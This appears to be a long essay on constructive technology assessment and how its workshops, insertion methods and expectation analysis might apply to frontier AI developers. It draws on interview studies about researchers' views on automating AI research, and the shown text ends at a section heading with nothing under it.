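# Technology assessment workshops with frontier AI developers: scenarios, stakeholder dialogue and their limits

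## What constructive technology assessment is and where it came from

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is technology assessment that tries to influence design and development by bringing more people and considerations into them. Its practitioners gather the makers of a technology and the people it will affect while the makers still have choices open, and use scenarios to get each side to state what it expects. The approach began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, and researchers there refined it in the 2000s on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are an obvious candidate for CTA, but nobody appears to have published an account of a workshop with them under that name. The case for one therefore rests on results from nanotechnology and from comparable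 AI exercises, such as interviews, multi-stakeholder workshops and tabletop games, and on inference from one to the other.

In a CTA workshop, developers meet people who might buy, regulate, live with or campaign about the technology. An analyst, usually a social scientist, prepares by spending months or years among the developers at their laboratories, conferences and planning meetings. The analyst then uses this research to write a few short scenarios, which the participants read in advance. Each scenario starts from the present state of the field and follows a different course. In one, a regulator might step in early; in another, several firms might form a consortium that consumer groups then join. The participants discuss which developments they find plausible, what they would do if these happened, and what that implies for decisions they face now.

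The Dutch government supported an early version, on meat substitutes, within a programme on sustainable technology that began in 1993. According to Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, representatives of universities, food firms, supermarkets, marketing organisations, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times. They discussed whether anyone could make protein foods appealing enough to displace meat and so reduce pressure on the environment. Instead of using written scenarios, each party described how it imagined people would use such a product, including its taste and consumers' first reactions. The developers learned that they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and redirected their research. Several firms and universities later started new research programmes. Schot, a historian of technology who helped to develop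 CTA, still criticised the exercise because the participants aimed at consensus throughout and never discussed the values people attach to food, and because nobody used the method in the research that followed.

### The late arrival of technology assessment

Technology assessment (TA), the older practice from which CTA departs, studies a technology's possible consequences to inform decisions before those consequences become fixed. It took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, as the environmental movement grew and people became less willing to learn of a technology's harms only after being hurt by them. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1974 to 1995, to give legislators early indications of likely benefits and harms.

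In practice, technology assessment came later in a technology's life than its advocates had hoped. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) summarised the pattern as "science proposes, society disposes". Assessors advised society on how to respond to what laboratories had already produced. They usually needed a political occasion to begin, and they worked at a distance from research. *Adapt or perish* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) describes traditional technology assessment as a technical affair for experts, often with a background in science or engineering, who claimed neutrality while treating technologies as tools for solving problems. The Congressional office never developed a way to bring in the informed views of ordinary people, according to *Reinventing Technology Assessment* in Issues in Science and Technology. After Congress closed the office, the Government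 Accountability Office began doing some expert studies in 2002.

The Dutch founders of CTA traced the problem to a division of labour. They argued that since the industrial revolution, some institutions have promoted technology while others have tried to control it. One ministry funds a new industry, for example, and another regulates its effects. Those trying to control a technology get involved late and know less about it than its developers. TA began as part of this effort at control. It could narrow the gap in knowledge but did not influence development itself, and some developers regarded it as harassment. Schot adds that the arrangement leaves nobody responsible for bad effects, because developers blame the way people use a product, while users blame developers for selling it and turn to the government for protection.

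In a 1984 policy memorandum, the Dutch government asked for a new kind of TA that would accompany decisions continuously and help people work out what they needed from a technology. Two years later the Netherlands Organization for Technology Assessment (NOTA) opened. Ministries, Parliament and advocates of public debate competed for its staff's time, and CTA was the option of working on technology development directly. One NOTA study recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its funds on impact studies that would inform its decisions. A large NOTA project called PRISMA got several firms to take the environment into account in their designs. But the firms settled on many small, easy improvements, and the more radical designs, which would have meant talking to environmental groups and users, did not come about.

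NOTA's own commitment was short. After an evaluation in 1992 it turned towards Parliament and public debate, took the name Rathenau Institute and did CTA only occasionally. University researchers carried the method on. Rip, Misa and Schot (1995), in *Managing technology in society*, published the papers of an international workshop on CTA at the University of Twente in 1991, and the standard statement of the method followed two years after the book. In it, Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, moved the aim from assessing impacts to broadening design, development and implementation. They named three general strategies:

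- Technology forcing sets a demand that existing products cannot meet, so that developers have to innovate.
- Strategic niche management gives an early technology a protected trial with real users, as in experiments with electric vehicles.
- Loci for alignment are places where developers and others can adjust their plans to one another.

A stakeholder workshop is one such place. CTA is wider than the workshop, since a regulator can practise technology forcing without holding a meeting, but in either form it has to influence the design. The encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* reserves the name for practices that focus on influencing design and technical change. Schot describes a case that fails this test. In 1995 residents of Groningen organised four intensive workshops on the city's traffic and produced several feasible systems, but the traffic engineers were not there,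 so the residents never met the people who do the designing. In a consultation on enlarging Rotterdam's harbour, which began in 1996, many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out of the open discussions and commented only afterwards. Of the participants who answered a survey, 71% said that citizens had little influence on the outcome, although the final decision included studies and measures that Schot thinks would not otherwise have been adopted.

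### Collingridge's dilemma

CTA practitioners want early contact with developers because of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its consequences to decide what to change. By the time the consequences are clear, firms have built factories, users have formed habits and other products have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, public concern about the internal combustion engine came long after it had reached the market.

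Early ignorance about a technology is a bigger obstacle to forecasting its effects than to discussing plausible ones. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger*, compares two chemists who thought about atomic energy. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1962 that neither he nor Bertrand Russell had been able to name a technical use for relativity theory in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb. He concluded that nobody can steer science towards social ends. Frederick Soddy had been writing for the public about the energy in the atom since the first years of the century, though he had no idea how anyone would release it. In 1914 he recommended to his students an H. G. Wells novel that described atomic war. Guston's point is that a scientist can discuss several plausible outcomes, and act on them, long before the evidence supports a forecast. He does not claim that Soddy predicted the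 bomb. He also notes that Soddy failed to convince either the public or colleagues such as Polanyi.

Designers can also make it easier to change course later. Schot recommends that they defer choices where they can and treat anticipation as a regular task throughout a project. He cites a waste disposal site whose design allowed changes at later stages, which gave engineers and local groups time to negotiate what would count as safe. Guston and Sarewitz likewise favour small decisions with close monitoring. They observe that building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce hurricane damage, even though nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far ahead.

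Both replies reduce the dilemma but don't remove it. Some technologies are hard to develop in small steps, and a meeting held very early may give outsiders little to discuss. Guston and Sarewitz concede that their activities could be too abstract to attract non-experts. Early intervention also favors the design stage, although regulators, buyers and rival products continue to shape a technology long afterward.

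### Anticipatory governance and real-time technology assessment

American researchers developed a related programme called anticipatory governance, which aims to build a society's capacity to steer emerging technology through foresight, public engagement and the integration of social and natural science. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* describes it as a "broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing technologies while they can still be managed. The three parts come from Barben, Fisher and colleagues' *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008), and the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University put them into practice from 2005.

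Foresight here means laying out several plausible futures for discussion without predicting which will happen. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, reports a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was building a table-top device to detect disease from small samples of blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear, after which the researchers changed the focus of their work. Engagement brings in the lay public, as in a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement that the center held at six places across the United States in 2008. For integration, the center trained ten doctoral students to work alongside scientists in twenty laboratory studies in North America, Europe and East Asia. The findings typically included changes in laboratory practice. The center is reporting on its own projects, however, and Guston gives few details of what changed.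 He also holds that the three activities depend on one another. For instance, public discussion needs scenarios, and the values citizens express matter little until someone takes them into the laboratory.

Real-time technology assessment, which Guston and Sarewitz had proposed in 2002, supplied the center's research agenda. It consists of four activities that run at the same time as the scientific work:

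- historical case studies of comparable technologies, such as earlier medical implants for research on artificial cells;
- mapping of who is researching what, and where;
- surveys and media analysis to follow what the public knows and fears;
- assessment of possible impacts, in which researchers and lay people work on scenarios together.

To check the result, Guston and Sarewitz proposed that assessors write an initial scenario with a laboratory, have the scientists and lay participants revise it into alternatives, and then record whether the research follows an alternative or the original. This record would at best suggest that the exercise had influenced the research, since a laboratory may change direction for many reasons. Guston and Sarewitz also write that their approach differs from CTA in that it does not use controlled experiments with the technology itself, tracks opinions over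 time, and combines scenarios with history.

The approaches differ most in whom they address. CTA addresses parties who already have some power over a technology or an organised stake in it, such as firms, funders, regulators, professional users and campaign groups. Real-time TA focuses on the link between research laboratories and the lay public. Anticipatory governance has the widest audience, since its advocates want scientists, policymakers and citizens generally to become better at thinking ahead. Critics have objected that CTA's narrower audience makes it not democratic enough, but it suits cases where a few organisations make most of the decisions.

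### Enactors, comparative selectors and the pull of promises

Developers and outsiders often talk past each other even when both act in good faith. The management scholars Raghu Garud and David Ahlstrom showed in 1997 that insiders and outsiders judge a technology differently because of their positions in relation to it. Arie Rip turned this distinction into one between two roles, enactors and comparative selectors. An enactor is trying to realise a technology and sees the world as helping or hindering that project. A comparative selector, such as a user, regulator or campaign group, weighs the technology against other options.

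Suppose a company offers hospitals an AI model that summarises patients' records. The product team is the enactor. The hospital is a comparative selector, because it could also buy simpler software or hire more clerks, and it wants to know what each option would cost and how each would fail. If a nurse asks who will check the summaries, the product team is likely to treat the question as an obstacle to adoption and answer with the hours the model will save, though the nurse may only have wanted to know who will do the checking. Enactors who answer this way in public tend to cast the questioner as an opponent of progress, which leads to sharper questions.

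People and organisations can move between these positions. The same AI company becomes a comparative selector when it chooses between chip suppliers. Greenpeace, usually a critic of industry, became an enactor for a while in Germany when it worked with scientists and a manufacturer on an environmentally friendly refrigerator. Garud and Ahlstrom used the term "bridging event" for an occasion where the two sides can examine each other's view of the technology, such as a US Food and Drug Administration hearing. A CTA workshop is a deliberately designed bridging event in which the social scientist acts, as Zwart and colleagues put it, as a mediator between separate worlds.

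Enactors also need other people to believe in the technology. The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future affect funding, recruitment and rules in the present. Harro van Lente, in *Promising Technology* (1993), described how a promise becomes a requirement. To win money and attention, researchers claim that a technology will do something valuable. Funders and firms accept the claim and write it into their agendas as targets. The researchers then have to meet those targets, as do colleagues who never made the promise but now depend on the same funds. Competitors join because they would fall behind if the promise came true without them. Borup, Brown and colleagues, in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), drew such studies together and stressed that shared expectations coordinate people who have no common employer, and that disappointment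 often follows early enthusiasm.

Nanotechnology followed much of this pattern. The US government put more than $400 million into the field in fiscal year 2001, justifying the money by promising sweeping benefits, and in 2003 Congress wrote the national programme into law. Guston noted that by 2010 most nanotechnology products on sale still gave little hint of the revolutionary potential behind the investment. For a workshop organiser, this means a developer's forecast is seldom just an opinion. Investors, staff and partners may already have acted on it, and the person who voices it may not be free to withdraw it in front of others.

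### From nanotechnology laboratories to frontier AI companies

Two parts of the definition of a frontier AI developer matter for CTA. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so the people it affects do not all belong to one sector with one regulator. "Of its time" means that which developers count as frontier changes as the leading models change. The laboratories where researchers refined CTA differed from frontier AI developers in most respects, including who funded them.

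Public funding gave assessors access to nanotechnology research. The Dutch national nanotechnology programme included a TA component and paid for the doctoral students who carried it out. In the United States, the 2003 law required large publicly funded nanotechnology centers to address the societal implications of their work, and called for regular public input and for the integration of societal concerns into research. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so an analyst who wants to join their planning meetings usually has no grant condition to cite.

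Public funding did not guarantee much research on society and ethics, however. According to Guston, such research received less than 1% of federal spending on nanotechnology. He also compared two large American synthetic biology efforts, one funded by the National Science Foundation and the other privately, and judged that neither had created a robust capacity for anticipatory governance. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a funder has to want such work and keep asking for it. A private company that wanted it could in principle do as well as a public laboratory.

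AI companies are also closer to the market than most nanotechnology researchers were. Most nanotechnology research was years away from a product, so the design was still open and it was hard to say who the stakeholders were. An AI company already has customers and critics who can speak from experience, and it is training its next model while they use the current one. It therefore faces both sides of Collingridge's dilemma at once. The effects of the released model are becoming visible as it becomes harder to replace, while the next model can still be changed but its effects are largely unknown. Workshop organizers have to decide which of the two models the workshop is about.

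University scientists also have more control over their work than engineers at AI companies do. A scientist who hears a good objection can often change a research question quickly, but an engineer may agree with the objection and have no say over what the company trains or releases. Academic laboratories also publish most of their work, while companies have reasons to keep theirs secret. Even in nanotechnology, CNS-ASU's *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance* recorded that small companies might "go dark" for a time or not apply for patents. AI is easier to assess in one respect, because the frontier developers are few enough that their representatives could all attend one workshop, whereas Guston and Sarewitz judged nanotechnology too large and scattered for any single assessment.

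In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) start with the organisations that adopt AI rather than those that develop it. They propose anticipatory governance for AI in nuclear energy, where regulators and plant operators have long experience of safety rules. They note that earlier applications of anticipatory governance to technologies such as self-driving cars and solar geoengineering built only the public-engagement part, one project at a time. A sector like nuclear energy can set conditions for the AI it accepts. But the developer still decides what a general-purpose model learns and when to release it, so an analyst who wants to discuss those decisions has to get the developer to take part.

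## Reaching developers and finding out what they expect

Before a CTA workshop, the analyst needs to know what the developers are planning, what they expect other people to do, and which of their decisions are still open. Publications provide only part of this information. In the Dutch nanotechnology programme, Arie Rip and Douglas Robinson used the name "insertion" for the analyst's long stay among the developers as a knowledgeable visitor. Three recent studies of AI researchers have instead relied on single interviews. An interviewer can learn in an hour what someone says they expect, but is much less likely to learn why they say it.

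### Insertion in the world of nanotechnology

Insertion begins with the analyst visiting laboratories, conferences and the events where companies and institutes draw up roadmaps, which are shared plans of what they expect to develop and when. The analyst goes to so many places because decisions about a technology are made at several levels. A scientist chooses an experiment, but a funding programme or an industry roadmap may already have narrowed the choice. Other social scientists have worked inside one laboratory at a time, as in the Socio-Technical Integration Research project that Erik Fisher led at Arizona State University. They see the daily work in more detail, but much of what shapes it happens elsewhere.

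The analyst then has to become someone developers find worth talking to. This takes enough knowledge of the science to follow a discussion, and something to offer in return. Robinson had been to many laboratories and meetings, so he could tell scientists how he thought the field as a whole was developing and ask whether they agreed. Their corrections improved his overview, and they could see that he knew the subject. It also helped that he had publications nanoscientists might find useful. He did this for several years in Frontiers, a European network of institutions that developed nanotechnology instruments for the life sciences, and by his own account went from being a foreigner there to being a regular.

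While moving about, the analyst works out who depends on whom. In food packaging, for example, producers and retailers held off investing in nanotechnology because they did not know whether consumers would accept it or how governments would regulate it. An analyst who talked to only one company might have concluded that it was not interested, but talking to several would show that they were all waiting and would probably continue to unless somebody intervened. The analyst later uses this kind of diagnosis as the starting point for the scenarios.

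The analyst has to stay distinct from the hosts throughout, and Rip and Robinson name two dangers. An analyst who goes native comes to see the technology as its developers do and stops asking an outsider's questions. An analyst can also end up in a service role, doing useful jobs for the hosts and losing the freedom to decide what to look at. But being useful also helps an analyst gain access. Robinson contributed to roadmaps and explained how innovations tend to develop, and scientists accepted him partly because this helped them. To keep his distance, he regularly left to work and publish in his own discipline, so that everyone could see he had a job other than helping nanotechnology along. Rip and Robinson add that nanoscientists and policymakers tended to treat social scientists as support staff, which suggests that the service role was the more common problem.

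The evidence that insertion works comes from the people who practised it. They report that nanoscientists regarded them as dubious intruders in 2004 but welcomed them some years later. They attribute the change mainly to public concern about the risks of nanotechnology and official calls for responsible development, which gave scientists a reason to listen to someone who could help them respond. An equally skilled analyst might not be welcomed in a field without such pressure. A scientist who has explained her plans to a visiting analyst may also start to think about them differently. Rip and Robinson welcome this, since they want developers to reflect more on what they do, but it makes the effect of the workshop itself harder to identify later.

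### Access to frontier AI companies

Frontier AI has counterparts to most of the places Robinson visited, but an outsider can enter only some of them. Machine-learning conferences are the easiest to enter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found eight of their 25 interviewees through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest conferences. An analyst can attend such workshops to meet researchers and learn what they are working on. But company staff present research there that their employer allows them to publish, and an analyst is unlikely to hear them decide what to train next.

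Roadmapping is harder to observe. In nanotechnology, many organisations drew up roadmaps together, so a visitor could watch them negotiate. A frontier AI company plans its next model internally, and outsiders usually hear of the plan when someone announces it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the company's podcast to describe a plan to build automated researchers that would improve AI further. Outsiders can learn the goal from the announcement, but not who inside the company doubted it or what the company gave up to pursue it. The intended audience may also have included investors, recruits and competitors.

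The companies' offices are private workplaces, and analysts get in by invitation or by taking a job. They can still reach the community around the companies, made up of former employees, staff of non-profit groups, and people who have passed through the same training programmes. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their interviewees through personal networks, including contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains researchers in AI safety and also funded the study. This community is probably the closest thing in frontier AI to Robinson's conferences and network meetings, but an analyst could also go native there by absorbing the companies' assumptions about how fast AI will improve and which risks matter. People in the community may share these assumptions even when they strongly criticise the companies.

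An outsider could get closer by doing something the companies need, such as testing models. That role would carry a serious risk, because the company would decide what the tester sees and could end the arrangement. Owen (2024) offered something useful in a milder way. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, he showed his interviewees draft tests of how well AI systems do AI research and asked for their opinion. The researchers could influence tests that might later apply to their own field, and Owen learned how they understood their work. The UK AI Safety Institute paid for the study, so he did not need money from the researchers' employers.

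### Comparing what actors expect of each other

Once people are talking, the analyst needs a way to compare their expectations. For the Dutch programme, van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, worked out a method and applied it to lab-on-a-chip technology, which moves small amounts of fluid through tiny channels on a chip to analyse them. He collected positioning statements, in which someone says what an organisation or group will do in the future. Each statement goes into a database with five fields:

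- the actor who makes the statement;
- the actor whom the statement is about;
- the activity or device concerned;
- the reason, if the speaker gives one;
- an example, if the speaker gives one.

In van Merkerk's illustration, a company says that general practitioners will use portable devices to measure blood values, because this will help them screen patients. The company goes in the first field, the practitioners in the second, the use of the devices in the third and the help with screening in the fourth. If the same actor is in the first two fields, the speaker is describing its own future role. All the statements must be about one topic, because an actor may have different roles in, for example, blood testing and drug development.

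The analyst sorts the statements in the database by the actor they are about, then checks whether the other actors agree on what this actor will do. If they agree, the analyst checks whether the actor also expects to do it. Otherwise, the analyst skips the second check because there is no shared expectation to compare with the actor's own.

Suppose an analyst interviews four parties about the earlier example of an AI model that summarises patients' records, and asks who will check the model three years from now. The answers are invented for illustration.

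| Actor | What the other three expect of it | Do they agree? | What it expects to do | Does it accept the role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Hospital: guarantee accuracy. Regulator: publish test results. Nurses' union: pay for harm from errors. | No | Publish test results | No shared role to accept |
| Hospital | Have staff check every summary | Yes | Have staff check a small sample | No |
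| Regulator | Test the model before sale | Yes | Investigate complaints after sale | No |
| Nurses' union | Negotiate time for checking | Yes | Negotiate time for checking | Yes |

Taken together, the parties' answers show that nobody outside the developer plans to test the model before sale and that hospital staff will read only a few of the summaries, although the other parties are counting on both checks. An analyst who interviewed each party alone could miss these gaps, because each would sound well prepared. A workshop organiser would want to raise these gaps while the parties can still change their plans. The developer's row shows a different problem. The other parties have not settled what they want from the developer, so it can satisfy one of them and disappoint the other two.

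Van Merkerk took his statements from 54 scenarios of lab-on-a-chip technology in 2010. He had constructed these with scientists, companies, health professionals, officials and others in interviews for his workshops. The scenarios contained 660 positioning statements, of which 280 concerned point-of-care testing, which a doctor or patient can do without sending a sample to a central laboratory. Nearly everyone in the field knew this vision, but they disagreed about who would do what. Other groups expected large companies to sell self-tests to consumers, but the large companies themselves were divided. Other groups also expected patient organisations to promote the tests, but those organisations mentioned no such role for themselves. Government officials saw themselves as encouraging the technology, whereas everyone else expected them to react to it. Everybody agreed on only a few roles, including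 that of patients, who would use the devices to monitor their treatment.

Van Merkerk also drew a network with an arrow from each speaker to each actor the speaker mentioned, using thicker arrows for more statements. The network shows who is missing from other people's plans. Doctors and hospitals received by far the most arrows, but the other parties disagreed about whether these two groups would accept the tests. Health insurers, whose decision to pay for a new test can determine whether it is affordable, expected to play an active part, but the other parties hardly mentioned them. From this he inferred that insurers would probably stay out of innovation projects at the time. That is plausible, but he was comparing statements about the future and did not follow what insurers did. Consumers, employers and people in poorer countries contributed no scenarios, so nobody could say whether they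 accepted the roles that others gave them.

The method would suit frontier AI, where a few companies, regulators and large customers depend on each other and may each assume that another will handle a problem. But it has to treat an organisation as having one view. Van Merkerk's large companies failed the second test because they disagreed among themselves, and a single "AI developers" category could hide similar disagreement. With so few frontier companies, it would be better to enter each one separately, although that makes it easier to work out who said what. Company employees who agree to an interview also tend to speak for themselves. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that they were giving their own perspective and not necessarily their organisation's. An analyst would need to hear from someone entitled to speak for the company before entering such answers as the company's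 view of its own role.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Owen's study and one by Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson came before the larger study by Field and colleagues. All three concern the automation of AI research. Owen interviewed eight researchers from industry, non-profit and academic laboratories. He asked them to describe their daily work and then to predict how AI would change it over the next five years. All eight expected AI to mainly affect engineering tasks such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed on how much of this work it could take over. Two thought that AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. One of the most pessimistic called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

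Owen's sample was small, but his use of concrete tasks is worth copying. One task was to fit a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other, into an existing model and measure the result. One researcher said an AI system that could do this would automate work that takes up 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days on a project of several months. A general question about "automating AI research" would have hidden this difference. In the full report, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the two most optimistic researchers wanted tests of AI agents working alone, while the two most pessimistic put most weight on measuring how much AI tools help human researchers. An analyst who brings only one of these measures to a workshop therefore favours one side's expectations.

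Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked each to imagine a company in which every employee has 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies the available mental labour by 900. The interviewees first considered how much faster one of their own projects would have gone. They then estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI progress as a whole might be only 2 to 20 times faster, because experiments would still need computing power and time to run. These answers do not show whether the researchers expected such a company to exist. Several objected that the scenario left out the rest of the world, such as how the company would deal with society. The interviewers found all five through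 their own professional networks and said the sample best represented researchers who expect fast progress.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them, about 14%, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, which the researchers defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. Of the 25, seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an ever faster pace. Eight came through the conference workshops and ten through personal networks and recommendations. At the end of each interview, the interviewer asked who else had thought about the subject or might disagree.

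The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 main questions about how AI might speed up AI research, what organisations would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were. Participants could skip questions and could withdraw or change their answers within 48 hours. The researchers removed names, generalised details that might identify someone, and let participants review their quotations before publication. Complete anonymity is difficult to achieve in a small field. An appendix names the university of one doctoral student whom the main table describes only by role. A similar detail about an employee of one of five companies could narrow the possibilities to a single team.

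Twenty of the 25 participants placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other risk. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could understand or control it, and six feared that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else. Participants mostly expected a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that carry out research on their own. They disagreed about the possible obstacles. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and many thought good ideas would be harder to automate.

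They were also divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if crossed. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a score on a test, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a limit set too early would block useful work. Some of these sceptics preferred compulsory reporting, and almost all participants favoured more transparency in some form. A workshop discussion of what companies should report would therefore start from some common ground, whereas a proposal for a fixed limit would probably divide the developers.

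Field developed the thematic codes alone, after conducting and reading the interviews, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. For the charts that compare groups of participants, the researchers used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, whose employees were among the people they studied. They gave it one anonymised transcript at a time and let it answer "unsure". However, their example prompt also includes the participant's type of organisation. This could lead Claude to read a vague answer as confidence when it comes from a company researcher and as doubt when it comes from an academic. The researchers do not report checking Claude's classifications against a human reader's. These problems weaken the charts, especially where they compare companies with universities, but do not affect the quotations.

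### Why company and university researchers disagree

The clearest difference in the study was between company researchers and academics. All seven company researchers had thought about AI systems that improve themselves, and said that their colleagues regularly discussed the possibility, with encouragement from leaders. Most saw a fairly clear path towards it. Academics were more likely to think that it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and some had hardly considered the question. One student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher thought that people exaggerated the idea of a sudden jump, because the change was already happening gradually.

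In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) set out three explanations from his interviewees. The first is selection, as people who believe in the technology leave universities for the high salaries and large research budgets at companies. The second is experience. Company researchers have watched several generations of models exceed expectations, and say that outsiders have not felt how fast this happened. The third is hype, as companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to convince investors. The original study adds that academics have seen AI fail to deliver on large promises before, and that peer reviewers reward criticism. One professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia".

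The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Former company employees might help, because they have worked at a company but are no longer employed by one. The four in the study had mixed views on whether the path to automated research was clear, while current employees mostly thought it was. This difference could arise because working at a company affects what people say, but it could equally arise because doubters are more likely to leave, and four people are too few to decide the question anyway. Seniority further complicates the comparison with academics. All the current and former company participants were research scientists, whereas five of the nine academics were doctoral students, who may have more to lose by talking about an unfashionable subject.

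The way the researchers found people may have made the divide look larger or smaller than it is. They looked for critics as well as supporters of the intelligence explosion, which would bring in more sceptical academics than a random sample. But they also recruited from a workshop on self-improving models, and any academics they found there probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do. Field and colleagues say that the sample was not random and that they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews are better evidence that both ways of thinking exist, and of the reasons people give for them, than of how common each is among academics or developers.

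### Self-selection and non-response

Of the 182 researchers invited, 157 are missing from the results. The share of all those invited who thought that automated AI research was among the worst risks could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of the missing researchers thought so, to 97%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews alone are not enough to determine where in that range the true figure lies. Field and colleagues do not say how many invitations went to company employees, so the response rate at the companies is also unknown.

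Some of the researchers who declined interviews were probably busy. Others may have found the topic silly or worried about what their employer would think. The interviews overstate concern if sceptics declined because the subject bored them, and understate it if worried employees declined because they feared for their jobs. An analyst could ask people who decline for a one-line reason, and record how many invitations went to each company and through which route. The analyst could also ask everyone invited one short question about the topic, which some might answer even if they refuse an interview.

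Earlier research on AI faced this problem too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reports a survey of the hundred most cited researchers in the field, carried out for a book that appeared in 2014. In the invitation, Bostrom and Müller warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied, and they asked people to answer even if they thought the exercise futile. Nearly everybody might answer a questionnaire that takes a few minutes, but an organiser cannot expect that for an hour's conversation about a sensitive subject, and a day-long workshop will lose still more people. The developers who come to a CTA workshop will therefore probably be unusually interested in its subject or unusually willing to talk to outsiders, and organisers should not assume that they represent their colleagues.

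### What developers' answers measure

Participants in the study by Field and colleagues were anonymous and spoke only for themselves, which encouraged them to say what they privately believed. The company researchers also did not all repeat one message. One opposed fixed limits on AI because they might block harmless progress, while another said that it would be a major milestone if people could no longer understand how a model works. But the interviews were slightly leading. The interviewer came from a programme for AI safety research, supplied a definition of an intelligence explosion and asked directly how worried people were about automated AI research compared with other risks. The figure of 20 out of 25 would be stronger evidence if participants had raised the subject unprompted.

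Company culture is harder to separate from belief. When leaders bring a subject up and colleagues discuss it every week, an employee may adopt the shared view without examining it closely. Participants told Field that their colleagues mostly thought as they did. If that is right, seven interviews at a handful of companies contain fewer than seven independent opinions. This matters less for a CTA workshop than for a forecast, because the shared view affects what a company decides to work on even if some employees privately doubt it. An organiser needs to understand that view to know how the company is likely to act.

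Critics are most likely to explain these expectations as promotion, because a warning that AI may soon build its own successors also advertises the companies that could make such AI. Anonymous employees gain little from advertising, so deliberate salesmanship in the interviews is unlikely, but they may still have come to believe what their company tells investors. Later events show how hard it is to separate promotion from sincere belief. According to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such work. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

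The statement makes it less likely that only the few people who agreed to be interviewed held this concern. It does not show how many employees could have signed but refused, or how many signed because their leaders had. A signature on someone else's text is also not a good measure of what a person expects. Private interviews and public statements now express the same concern, so an analyst who hears it in another interview cannot tell from that alone whether it is a belief, a company habit or part of the company's public image.

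Asking what would change someone's mind is more useful, because the analyst can check the answers later. Twenty-two of Field's interviews contain such answers, including an AI system that trains a new model by itself, a better training method that an AI system invents and tests at large scale, and 10,000 lines of code without an error. A person who names a milestone and then dismisses it when it arrives is probably defending a position, but the analyst can only check this if someone recorded the milestone first. Field's essay lists top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad among milestones passed since the interviews, but one participant had already cited results from that competition during the study.

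Summaries can also make a group sound more united than it was. In the essay, Field writes that his interviewees do not disagree about whether AI can improve itself recursively. In the study, however, two interviewees clearly dismissed the premise, and people in 16 interviews doubted that progress would become explosive. An analyst preparing a workshop from published summaries might leave these doubts out of the scenarios. The transcripts would be a better source, but the researchers promised to delete them when the study ended, unless a participant asked otherwise. This protects the participants but prevents anyone else from searching the transcripts for positioning statements. A later study could ask for consent to keep a database of such statements without the full transcripts.

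A single round of interviews goes out of date quickly in AI. When Owen published his study in 2024, his most pessimistic participants expected modest help from coding tools. By August 2026, as Field notes, Anthropic was reporting that its engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI, though it cautioned that productivity had probably not risen as much. Field proposes that CAISI, a US government centre for AI, run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show who changes their mind and after what events, much as Robinson learned by returning over several years. But employees might speak less freely to a government agency that could one day help to regulate their employer, and those who want regulation might be the most eager to talk. An independently funded university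 group would reduce these problems but could offer the companies less in return for access.

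## Turning expectations into scenarios

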